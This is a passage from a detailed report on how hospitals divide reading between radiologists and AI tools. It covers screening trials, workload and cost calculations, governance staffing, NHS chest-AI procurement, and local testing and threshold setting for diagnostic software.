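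The trial's main question was whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because the upper end of that interval is just within the limit, the result shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, introduced the findings as "significant decreases" in interval cancers, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

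The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Many of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity doesn't show how much the extra detections helped patients, because detecting a harmless cancer also raises it.

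The types of cancer are reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade type, which is most likely to be harmless.

Allocation by AI saves work because it assigns a second radiologist only to the scans most likely to show cancer. In the trial's first 80,000 women, there was one cancer per 14 mammograms that scored 10 and one per 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. A cancer with a low score could be missed, because only one radiologist reads the scan and that radiologist knows the AI rated it as low risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara gives the top score to 93.5% of cancers found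 at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. But it gives the top score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, no better than before. Some of those cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram.

Radiologists in the MASAI trial overruled the AI. They were told to recall every woman whose scan was "extra high risk", except for obvious false positives, but recalled only 38.9% of these women. MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from the allocation, the visible scores or the marks. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on the rest.

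### Counting the readings for 10,000 mammograms

The workload under these arrangements is easiest to compare for a single programme. Suppose that it screens 10,000 women, that the AI can process every mammogram, and that:

- One radiologist reading one mammogram counts as one reading. A consensus discussion involves two radiologists, so it counts as two.
- With two radiologists, 7.38% of mammograms go to consensus. With one radiologist plus AI, 8.95% do. Both rates are from ScreenTrustCAD.
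- With AI allocation, 7.2% of mammograms get a second radiologist, as in MASAI. The consensus rate stays at 7.38%, because AI hardly changed that rate in MASAI (3.8% compared with 3.7%).

| Arrangement | First readings | Second readings | Consensus readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,476 | 21,476 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 10,000 | 0 | 1,790 | 11,790 |
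| AI allocation | 10,000 | 720 | 1,476 | 12,196 |

Using AI as one of the two readers saves 45% of the readings, and AI allocation saves 43%. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, each approach saves a little under 200 hours.

But a consensus discussion probably takes longer than an ordinary reading. If it takes each radiologist five times as long, the savings shrink to 31% and 34%, and AI allocation saves more work. The two arrangements save the same amount when a discussion takes each radiologist about 2.3 times as long as a reading. A programme should therefore time its consensus discussions before choosing an arrangement based on workload.

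The AI's threshold also matters, since a lower one sends more cases to consensus. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32%. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and found that the threshold needed resetting.

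### US hospitals and emergency CT

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a US hospital in this example would start from 10,000 readings and have no second reading to remove. If it copied Capio's arrangement, including the consensus discussions, its workload would rise to 11,790. AI might still find more cancers there, but the hospital would have to justify using it by the additional cancers found, not by time saved. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Hall that there is no reimbursement for the costs of implementing AI.

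The gains in accuracy may not transfer either. MASAI provides little evidence about how a lone radiologist with AI would handle the cases that matter most. A single radiologist read 92% of the mammograms in the AI group, but among the first 40,000 women in that group, 208 of the 244 cancers were in scans that two radiologists read. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists at a consensus discussion dismissed 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised. In a US reading room, the radiologist who had just read the scan would usually make that decision.

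Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards, about 2% in MASAI, so AI might have a different effect on recalls where the starting rate is higher. Amy Patel, a radiologist at the University of Kansas, told Hall that more US studies with single readers are needed. That seems right, and their control group should have one radiologist reading without AI.

Emergency CT differs even more from breast screening. A screening result can wait for a consensus discussion, but a patient with bleeding in the brain needs an answer within minutes, often from the only radiologist on duty. An emergency scan may also show many conditions, whereas radiologists read screening mammograms for one disease. A low score for bleeding doesn't rule out a fracture or a tumour, so it can't justify a less careful reading of the whole scan.

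Low-risk scans are still attractive candidates for automation. Nancy Pham, a neuroradiologist at Stanford, points out that most emergency head CTs without contrast dye are normal. But she warned that the safety bar for a tool that screens out normal scans would be "incredibly high" because "the brain is unforgiving" (Keen, *Automation, not replacement*, 2026).

### Matching the arrangement to the task

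For emergency scans, the case for triage is strongest because it prevents delays and the radiologist still reads every scan. A hospital also worried about misses could add a delayed alert for a few dangerous findings, such as bleeding. PRAIM suggests that this would take little time, but that extrapolates from mammograms. The alert would also have to appear before anyone acts on the report.

A screening programme that already uses two radiologists has two good options. It can use AI to decide how many radiologists read each scan, as in MASAI, or use AI as one of the two readers, as at Capio. The first option has stronger evidence, because MASAI was randomised and followed women long enough to count interval cancers, so a programme that puts proven safety first should choose it. The second keeps the two opinions independent and records every disagreement between them, which gives a programme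 good reason to choose it if it wants to keep learning where its AI fails.

The delayed alert looks most promising where one radiologist reads each mammogram. It needs no second radiologist, and it interrupts only when the AI rates a mammogram highly suspicious after the radiologist has read it as normal. PRAIM tested it within double reading, so a hospital that uses single reading would need its own trial.

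Showing the AI's output from the start makes the most sense for measurement tasks, such as outlining a tumour or tracking its size from one scan to the next. The radiologist can check the outline against the image, and doing the same work by hand first would use up the time the software saves.

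## The staff, computing and money required

No matter how a hospital divides the reading, other staff have to send scans to the AI, return its results, check its performance and decide when to stop using it. The fullest description of this work is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and approved in May 2026. It is guidance, not a legal standard of care, and it sets no staffing levels.

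### The people

| Role | Work on an AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lead radiologist | Learns the tool's limits, represents its users on the governance group |
| Imaging IT staff | Set up servers or cloud services, move images and results securely, fix faults |
| Data scientist | Works out how many scans a local test needs, builds the data feeds for monitoring |
| Medical physicist | Checks that the scanners produce the kind of images the tool requires |
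| Technologists | Operate the scanners, spot and correct images that are too poor for the tool |
| Legal and privacy staff | Advise on what the FDA clearance covers, check contracts and data protection |
| Administrators | Handle purchasing and help run the programme |

The governance group brings these people together to oversee the choice, testing and monitoring of tools, and to withdraw tools when necessary. It should meet regularly and keep notes. The hospital needs an inventory that lists each deployed tool's version, purpose, test results and monitoring data. Without the version number, it can't tell whether an update changed a tool's accuracy.

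The group is also supposed to be impartial. A "clinical champion" proposes each new tool but should not be a member of the group, and manufacturers should stay out of discussions about deploying their own products. A large department can manage this easily, but in a small one, the only radiologist who knows much about AI may be the obvious person both to propose a tool and to judge it.

At a large UK teaching hospital, the AI board works with a patient and public group and has a virtual PACS for evaluating products, according to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*.

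Under the practice parameter, practices "should" track how each tool performs, but they "may" monitor how often radiologists override it. A hospital could therefore do everything the parameter firmly recommends and still fail the third test of a collaborative tool.

### ARCH-AI recognition

The College also runs a recognition scheme, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), launched in 2024. A hospital earns recognition by attesting that it follows the scheme's practices, which closely match the practice parameter. One of these, listed in the American College of Radiology's *Site Attestation Information*, is a documented process for local experts to assess each model on local data. *ARCH-AI + Assess-AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes the criteria as intentionally not prescriptive, so that hospitals can adapt them.

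Recognition is therefore evidence that a hospital has set up oversight of its tools, but it relies on the hospital's own account. The College is developing a formal accreditation programme, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the College expects its council to approve the programme in spring 2027.

The College's 2026 announcements do not give the number of recognised sites, but they name the first outside the United States, the University Hospital of Bern. The nearest published figure is for a different programme, the College's Assess-AI monitoring registry, in which 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled by June 2026. Coombs and colleagues list contributing to the registry among the criteria for ARCH-AI, so the two groups probably overlap, but registry enrolment cannot be used as a count of recognised sites.

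### Getting a scan to the tool and the answer back

One CT examination usually produces several sets of images, called series, and a tool may need just one. Software called an orchestration engine chooses it. At the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system based in Minnesota, the engine reads the labels attached to each new scan, such as the description of the series, and starts whichever algorithms match (Cook, Klug and colleagues, *State of the AI*, 2026).

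Some commercial tools rely on users to pick the image series, and Korfiatis, Kline and colleagues (2024) warn in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Radiology Workflow* that users can pick the wrong one. Automatic routing can also fail, as when one of Mayo's algorithms stopped receiving scans after the labelling of a series changed.

The algorithm then runs on the hospital's own computers or in the cloud. A result that arrives after the radiologist has signed the report can't affect it, so some tools need specialised hardware that returns an answer within seconds.

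Next, the engine converts the output into a standard medical image format and sends it to the PACS. For four of the 17 algorithms that Mayo's team has built and put into use, radiologists open the output in a separate viewer, where they can accept it, send it for correction or reject it. They can add accepted measurements to the report, labelled as coming from AI.

The accept and reject buttons also create a log of disagreements, and the engine logs each run and each technical failure. But the log of disagreements has large gaps even at Mayo. Imaging specialists correct the output of four more algorithms before doctors see it. For the other nine, staff review the output without formally recording their decisions.

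A hospital that buys tools one at a time may end up with several incompatible versions of this infrastructure. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT for which one tool writes its findings into the PACS, a second posts a score in its own worklist and a third requires a separate login. Each tool also defines "urgent" differently. A shared platform can bring the results together, but the hospital then depends on the platform's supplier.

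### Mayo Clinic builds its own

Mayo Clinic's radiology department has more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and an AI team of 40, The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* reported in May 2025. The team includes AI scientists, software engineers and data analysts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic radiology leads in AI use*.

Public counts of Mayo's AI models range from about 60 to more than 500, largely because they include different stages of work. In August 2025, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside Mayo Clinic's push to become health care's AI powerhouse* reported nearly 100 in use and hundreds more in development. Becker's Hospital Review's *6 things to know about Mayo Clinic's 97 AI algorithms* lists 97 in use and 270 in development. A year later, Matthew Callstrom, the radiologist who directs Mayo's generative AI programme,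 said in a CNN story carried by KION that about 150 were deployed. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models* counts models "in various stages of deployment".

Mayo probably had about 150 models in use in 2026 and several hundred more on the way. This is uncertain because ICT&health's *Inside Mayo Clinic's 150 AI models* (2026) includes models still under validation in the 150, and notes that Mayo publishes no complete list. Mayo Clinic Magazine's *Seeing the Unseen* (2025) put the number deployed at just over 60, perhaps because it used a stricter definition. The New York Times' 2025 figure of more than 250 probably included models in development.

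All these totals cover the whole health system, including software that reads heart tracings or writes up doctors' notes. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Mayo Clinic radiology leads in AI use* reports "hundreds" of models in radiology alone, but this looks like a garbled summary of the Becker's article with the same title, which reported 250 for the whole system.

Cook and colleagues describe 17 algorithms, which is a much firmer count for radiology, although it excludes products that Mayo buys. Twelve outline structures in the body, and some of these also measure them. The other five process images. Together the 17 run more than 10,000 times a week, but one algorithm that measures body composition accounts for nearly four-fifths of the runs. Most of the runs produce useful measurements, and few resemble a second opinion on a diagnosis.

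Mayo does not disclose its spending on AI, the Star Tribune reports. It has its own Nvidia supercomputing cluster and a ten-year cloud partnership with Google, both of which radiology shares with other users. A hospital that builds its own tools also takes on work that a buyer can leave to the manufacturer. Korfiatis and colleagues list specialists in quality assurance, regulation and risk management among the people a hospital needs, and say that staff with the right mix of skills are hard to find.

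Richard Gray, who runs Mayo's Arizona operations, told Becker's that health systems with fewer resources don't need to copy its approach and can start with commercial products.

### Mercy buys a platform

Mercy, a system of 55 hospitals based in St. Louis, bought a platform from Aidoc that runs a collection of imaging tools through one connection to the hospital's systems. In August 2026, Mercy (2026) reported that it had installed 13 tools across more than 50 hospitals in four months, and that they analysed about 2.5 million cases a year. A month earlier, Mercy (2026) had listed 15 diagnostic uses and 3.6 million cases since January 2025. The case totals agree well, since 3.6 million in about 18 months is 2.4 million a year. The counts of 13 tools and 15 uses may differ only because some tools have more than one use.

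The four months followed years of preparation. AVIA's *The Journey to 50,000 New Findings Over 5 Months* (2026), a white paper that Mercy commissioned, explains that every Mercy site already used the same patient record system, the imaging systems were linked and Mercy owned its data platform. A hospital group with five record systems and three kinds of PACS should expect a slower and more expensive installation.

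Mercy kept some of the governance work after the purchase. A committee of lead physicians helps choose the tools, and each AI project has named owners, a required review and an entry in a central registry. But a platform's supplier may also do much of the monitoring. In a consortium of 12 health systems, Aidoc's software will manage deployment, integration and monitoring after introduction, according to Sutter Health's *Twelve U.S. Health Systems and Aidoc Unite*. This saves the hospitals work, but it means the company measures its own product. A hospital that wants independent oversight needs its own copy of the results and someone able to analyse them.

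The published evidence on Mercy has the same weakness. Mercy called AVIA's review independent, but Aidoc supplied the performance figures and Mercy confirmed them. The August announcement said the time from scan to result fell from 19.8 hours to 1.3 hours. The white paper shows that this applies only to roughly the slowest 10% of cases flagged for acute findings, so it is a poor guide to the average patient's wait.

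The white paper reports that, in a review of scans from before the AI was introduced, the AI flagged a problem that the radiologist had not reported in 27% of brain aneurysm cases and 3.5% of brain bleed cases. It doesn't show how many of these extra flags were correct, or whether Mercy still records such disagreements now that radiologists see the flags. Mercy has clearly managed to get AI to every hospital, but whether it has a lasting collaboration in the full sense is still an open question.

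### Published costs

Neither Mayo nor Mercy has published a price, and good figures are scarce elsewhere. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts a licence for one application at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, before deployment costs. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, a review, estimates $100,000 to $500,000 for implementation, including the licence, hardware, integration and training, plus $20,000 to $100,000 a year for software maintenance. These are broad estimates for one kind of tool and do not come from a survey of hospitals' accounts.

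Other sources confirm that the licence is only part of the cost. *A Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Abdominal Imaging* also lists staff time for tenders and negotiation, connections to the PACS, and continuing checks on hardware and software. A technologist at a Swedish hospital, quoted in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, spoke of "millions" for licences and hardware, presumably in kronor.

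AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* reports that nearly all of 31 studies of radiology AI found the tools cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the costs of adoption. The favourable results are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital should budget. In RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, the radiologist Eliot Siegel calls current economic models "dangerously narrow" for ignoring integration, cybersecurity, training and local testing.

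### A yearly budget for one tool

Suppose a US teaching hospital buys one detection tool and runs it on 20,000 relevant scans a year. The hospital already has a PACS and imaging IT staff, and it wants the tool to pass all four tests of collaboration. The average US radiologist earns over $350,000 a year, according to Fortune (2024). Assuming benefits add 25% and a radiologist works 1,800 hours a year, each hour of a radiologist's time costs about $240.

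| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | $60,000 | Sourced: near the middle of the published range |
| Setup, $100,000 spread over five years | $20,000 | Sourced: lowest published estimate. Assumed: five years |
| Cloud computing, storage and security | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Lead radiologist, 200 hours | $48,000 | Sourced: salary. Assumed: hours |
| Review of 1,000 disagreements, five minutes each | $20,000 | Sourced: salary. Assumed: number and time |
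| Review of 500 agreements, five minutes each | $10,000 | Sourced: salary. Assumed: number and time |
| Imaging IT, one day a week | $30,000 | Assumed |
| Data scientist, one day a week | $40,000 | Assumed |
| Physicist, technologist, legal and administrative staff, 100 hours | $12,000 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$250,000** | |

The total cost is $12.50 a scan. The licence accounts for about a quarter of that and staff time for nearly two-thirds, so a hospital that budgets only for the licence will have far too little money.

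The total is only a rough guide. It could be anywhere from about $10 to $19 a scan, given the published ranges for licence and setup costs. The setup estimate already includes some licensing, so the budget may count part of that twice. However, many radiologists at large hospitals cost more than $240 an hour, which would raise the total.

The table also leaves out any change in reading time, because the AI could lengthen or shorten it. If checking the AI's output adds 15 seconds to each scan, radiologists spend another 83 hours a year reading scans, which costs $20,000, or $1 a scan. If the AI saves 15 seconds a scan, the hospital gains the same amount.

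### Fixed costs and smaller hospitals

In the table, only the cost of reviewing disagreements, at $1 a scan, clearly grows with the number of scans. The other $230,000 is roughly fixed. A small hospital needs the same connection to its PACS as a large one, and it can't check far fewer agreements without making its accuracy figures too uncertain to use.

Some suppliers charge by volume, which helps smaller buyers. In pathology, for example, *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* cites prices starting at about £1 a slide, plus at least £15,000 for integration. The next table compares a flat licence of $60,000 with a charge of $3 a scan and leaves all other budget items unchanged. The two options cost the same at 20,000 scans.

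| Relevant scans a year | Cost per scan, flat licence | Cost per scan, $3 charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $116 | $89 |
| 5,000 | $47 | $38 |
| 20,000 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 100,000 | $3.30 | $5.70 |

Charging by volume narrows the gap but still leaves a large one, because most of the fixed cost is staff. This is consistent with *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which found that AI appears most economical at high volumes and fixed prices.

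A hospital with 2,000 relevant scans is unlikely to pay $116 for each, and will probably either buy the tool and cut the oversight or share staff with other hospitals. The data scientist and the two reviews are the easiest items to cut, because cutting them would not delay any patient's report. They cost the hospital with 20,000 scans $70,000 a year, or $3.50 a scan.

$250,000 is less than a large teaching hospital spends on one full-time radiologist, so money alone is a weak reason not to oversee a single important tool properly. Radiologists' time is harder to find. The budget includes 325 hours of it for one tool, and at that rate a dozen tools would need 3,900 hours, or more than two full-time radiologists. Radiology departments often can't fill the posts they already have.

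## Choosing, buying and testing a tool at one hospital

A hospital with enough money and staff still has to choose a product and test whether it works on its own patients. UK guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists (2024) covers most of the steps below, from evaluating products to silent testing and staff training. The hospital may have to stop at any step or return to the previous one.

| Step | What the hospital does | What should stop it |
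|---|---|---|
| State the need | Names the problem and measures it before AI arrives | The problem lies somewhere the tool can't reach |
| Compare products | Checks approvals, evidence and accuracy | No approved product is accurate enough for the task |
| Contract | Agrees price, settings, updates and exit terms | The supplier won't share results or give notice of updates |
| Connect | Links the tool to the PACS and worklist, completes privacy and safety reviews | Scans go astray, or the safety reviewer won't sign |
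| Test on past scans | Runs the tool on local scans with known answers | Accuracy falls below a limit set in advance |
| Run silently | Lets the tool analyse new scans while clinicians can't see its output | Results arrive late, or there are more alerts than staff can handle |
| Open to a few users | Lets trained staff use it on real patients | Users misread the output or rely on it too early |
| Open to all | Trains everyone else and widens access | Untrained staff can see the output, or nobody has the job of measuring performance |

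### Stating the need first

GPs in England order chest X-rays for patients whose symptoms might mean lung cancer. The LungIMPACT trial tested an AI tool that moves suspicious X-rays up the reporting queue at five NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals). In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway and advised against prioritising GPs' X-rays in this way. The median time to a radiologist's report fell, according to UCLH (2026), the hospital that led the trial, but the time from X-ray to diagnosis did not fall significantly.

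The trial left the rest of the pathway unchanged, so a patient whose X-ray was read sooner presumably joined the same queue for a CT scan. A hospital with a long wait for CT should therefore shorten that wait first. In *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), a Nuffield Trust interview, researchers who studied similar tools reported better outcomes at trusts without major CT shortages.

LungIMPACT gives more support to a hospital worried about missed findings. The AI and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. In some of these, the radiologist may have reported the finding and the AI missed it, but the number is still large enough to suggest that disagreements deserve more attention than the order of the queue.

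### Comparing products

Approved tools can differ widely in accuracy, so a hospital can't choose one on regulatory approval alone. Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals and colleagues ran seven commercial tools, all with the CE mark required for sale in the European Union, on chest X-rays from the same 5,235 patients. The tools' sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and their specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection*.

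The tools' positive predictive values ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%. Hall (2026) reports that 1.4% of the patients had lung cancer with a visible tumour, so patients flagged by the tool with the lowest value were hardly more likely to have cancer than the study's patients overall, and its alerts were almost useless to the radiologist. Only about 73 patients had cancer, so each sensitivity figure could be wrong by around ten percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between the best and worst tools.

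The best tool may depend on the hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays at one referral hospital. One was more sensitive for fractures, lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was more specific. A hospital mainly worried about missed nodules would choose the more sensitive tool, while one whose radiologists have no time to check false alarms would choose the more specific one.

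### The NHS chest programme

In 2023, NHS England launched a £21 million programme to put chest AI into 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, working through regional imaging networks. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the networks and looked closely at six trusts. They did 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. One of the two networks that declined to take part was struggling badly with the work, so the findings may understate the difficulties.

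| Milestone | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use on patients | December 2023 | April or May 2024 (published accounts differ) |
| 24 of 66 trusts using AI | | November 2024 |
| 43 of 66 trusts using AI | | June 2025 |

The plan allowed about a month between signing a contract and using the tool. The three networks took roughly two to six months to get a tool running at their first trust. A year and a half after the planned start, more than a third of the trusts were still not using one.

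Each network received between four and nine bids. Panels of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and others marked them, in some cases from documents alone. Panel members complained of too much technical paperwork, and some doubted they could tell the products apart. Suppliers' plans for connecting their products often ignored the local IT systems described in the specification. The networks ended up choosing only two of the 16 suppliers that had bid. A shared test like Sheffield's would have given the panels better evidence than the suppliers' own documents.

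Losing bidders then disputed the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. The networks had no power to sign contracts for their trusts, so some appointed a lead trust to sign, while others left each trust to do its own contracting. This added several more weeks. One supplier later went bankrupt, and the trust using its tool had to stop using it.

Trusts had different PACS and radiology record systems, so staff often had to repeat the connection work at each one. A network that had already standardised its systems avoided this. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common PACS, which may help with later tools but delayed this one. Trusts also had their own safety and privacy forms and often refused to accept anyone else's. Completed forms went to committees, some of which met rarely. One trust got approval faster by having its clinical safety officer join a project meeting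 and assess the hazards there.

Much of this work fell to clinical and IT staff who already had full-time jobs, during a busy winter. Sites with a dedicated project manager had an easier time. Careful accuracy testing doesn't appear among the main causes of delay, so skipping it would probably save little time.

The programme required trusts to measure their service before AI arrived, but seven of the ten networks found it hard to produce the figures quickly. The figures matter because other changes, such as new reporting codes, were already shortening backlogs at some sites before the AI was running, according to a later report on the same work, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). A simple before-and-after comparison would have made that improvement look like the AI's effect.

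Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, told Nuffield Trust he was surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the AI's effects. He was also surprised that this seemed to play no part in deciding which sites received money. NHS England did make sites share baseline figures before it released the money, but figures from before the AI arrived don't show that a trust can keep measuring the tool once it is in use.

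In June 2026 the government announced another £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029. According to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026), early data showed radiologists analysing scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". These figures aren't comparable, because the first is an average and the second covers only the most complex cases. In LungIMPACT, reporting time improved without a significant effect on the time to diagnosis.

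### Testing on past scans

Local acceptance testing means checking a tool on a hospital's own patients and scanners before general use. Leeds Teaching Hospitals, the large UK hospital with an AI board and a virtual PACS, has built an isolated environment for this testing, described in *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*. Staff copy scans from the clinical PACS to a separate server, where a script removes patients' identities. On-site software can then run products from different suppliers on those scans without affecting the clinical systems.

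The board meets monthly and scores each product on criteria that include legal compliance, technical performance, cost and ethics. It uses the scores to decide which products to test in detail. Keeping the reasons for these decisions on file helps when staff leave. The board also looked for software that explains scan results to patients but found no suitable product, so it helped run a hackathon on the problem.

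Leeds has not yet set pass marks for accuracy, and a shortage of IT staff has slowed the work. The missing pass marks are the more serious problem, because a hospital that sees the results before deciding what would be good enough will be tempted to accept whatever it gets.

*Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a Chinese regional medical centre that set a pass mark for its AI. The centre tested the AI on 10,000 past cases, each read by two expert radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements. It then ran a three-month pilot and went ahead after the AI and the radiologists agreed in more than 90% of cases. But overall agreement is a weak standard for an uncommon disease, because a tool that never flags the disease could pass.

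Sensitivity and specificity make better pass marks, and the hospital can use them to work out what alerts will be like for its own patients. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, and a hospital is considering it for two groups of 1,000 patients. (These inputs are illustrative.)

| | 15% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 150 | 50 |
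| Correct alerts | 132 | 44 |
| False alerts | 119 | 133 |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 25% |

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common a disease is, so it is a poor way to compare a tool's performance at different hospitals. Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies rightly says hospitals should run each tool on their own data. But AuntMinnie's *CMIMI* reports that Kottler would then compare the positive predictive value with the one in the FDA dataset. A hospital where the disease is common could match that figure even if the tool performs worse on its scanners. The hospital should compare sensitivity and specificity first.

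The next question is how many scans to test. To estimate sensitivity to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the number of diseased patients needed is approximately:

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ d²

With an expected sensitivity of 88% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 0.0025, or about 163 patients with the disease. To find that many by testing consecutive scans, the hospital needs roughly 1,090 scans at 15% prevalence and 3,260 at 5%. Estimating sensitivity separately for each of three scanners would take three times as many.

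A hospital can avoid most of this work by selecting scans whose diagnoses it already knows. With the same illustrative figures, about 163 scans with the disease and 186 without would be enough to measure sensitivity and specificity to within five percentage points. Staff would then calculate the positive predictive value from the real prevalence, because the hospital chose the share of scans with disease in the test set.

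However, the choice of scans can make a tool look better than it is. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by seven trusts in Greater Manchester. The trusts linked the regional cancer registry to their scan archive and found 1,282 patients with lung cancer and an abnormal chest X-ray. They left out cancers where the original report had described no abnormality. That makes sense for a triage tool, since moving a scan up the queue doesn't help if the radiologist then overlooks the cancer. But it means the test can't show how well the software would catch cancers that radiologists miss.

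In Greater Manchester, Annalise's software flagged at least 90.8% of the cancers. In the Sheffield comparison, which included a newer version of the Annalise product, no tool exceeded 77.8%. The gap is probably due partly to how patients were chosen and partly to Greater Manchester counting a flag for any of a long list of abnormalities as a success. A hospital that relied on only one of these figures could badly misjudge the product.

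### Running silently and setting the threshold

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the software analyses new scans but clinicians don't see the results. This shows whether new scans reach the tool and how many alerts it will produce on an ordinary day, which a test on past scans doesn't. A silent run in Greater Manchester covered 13,802 chest X-rays that GPs ordered in June and July 2024.

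The results helped the trusts configure the tool. Much detection software gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. Greater Manchester faced a similar trade-off because Annalise's software can report 124 findings, and each site has to decide which of them will move an X-ray up the queue.

| Findings that trigger priority | Sensitivity | Specificity | X-rays moved up | Positive predictive value |
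|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 79.1% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 2.6% |

Going from 18 findings to 32 would have prioritised about seven more cancers over the two months, but also caused 1,490 more false alarms. Going from 32 to 41 would have added only about two cancers and another 2,245 false alarms. A group of radiologists, reporting radiographers and chest physicians chose 32 findings, which would prioritise about 50 X-rays a day across the seven trusts. A department can check that figure against its staffing.

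These results are estimates, because nobody established which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did, or 138 patients. That is fewer than the 163 in the calculation above, so a short silent run can establish little about sensitivity when a disease is rare. The trusts also chose the findings using the same scans that produced the results, so the tool may do less well on new patients. Staff from Annalise and from the company that supplied the platform co-wrote the paper.

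Greater Manchester was allowed to make these changes because the approved triage use requires each site to choose its own triggers. Awais and Rehman (2026) argue in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* that regulators expect hospitals to test tools locally, but that a hospital may adjust a threshold only if the product's specification and the hospital's own governance rules allow it. Retraining the model on local scans will almost always require the supplier's involvement and a regulatory review. A hospital also can't turn a triage tool into a diagnostic one by changing a setting, because diagnosis is a different intended use.

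A contract can be stricter than the regulations, for example by letting only the supplier change the tool's settings. A hospital needs to know this before it signs, because if a silent run then produces too many false alarms, the hospital may have to restrict the tool to certain patients, abandon it or persuade the supplier to change the settings.

Hospitals may also be tempted to set thresholds for the wrong reason. Ramsay and colleagues expected NHS sites to adjust theirs in the early stages to control demand for follow-up scans. That is understandable if a hospital is short of CT slots, but raising the threshold can mean missing disease. The governance group should record how many cases it expects to miss as a result.

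### From a few users to all

Eight of the NHS networks started by training "super users", clinicians who then taught their colleagues. At the sessions that Ramsay and colleagues observed, suppliers demonstrated the tool on the local system, including its marks, its confidence bar and how to record agreement with its answer. Trainers told staff to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's. But eight of the ten networks also planned to use the AI for prioritisation. A radiologist who opens an X-ray labelled "critical" already has a good idea of what the AI found, so the first assessment isn't fully independent.

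Some staff still lacked confidence after training and wanted to practise on real cases. Senior clinicians asked who would be accountable for a missed diagnosis, which the training did not address. Both problems are reasons to keep the number of users small for longer.

At one site, the diagnostic system couldn't restrict the AI's output to particular people, so managers decided to keep a log of who had been trained. They recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely if they extended the tool to an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

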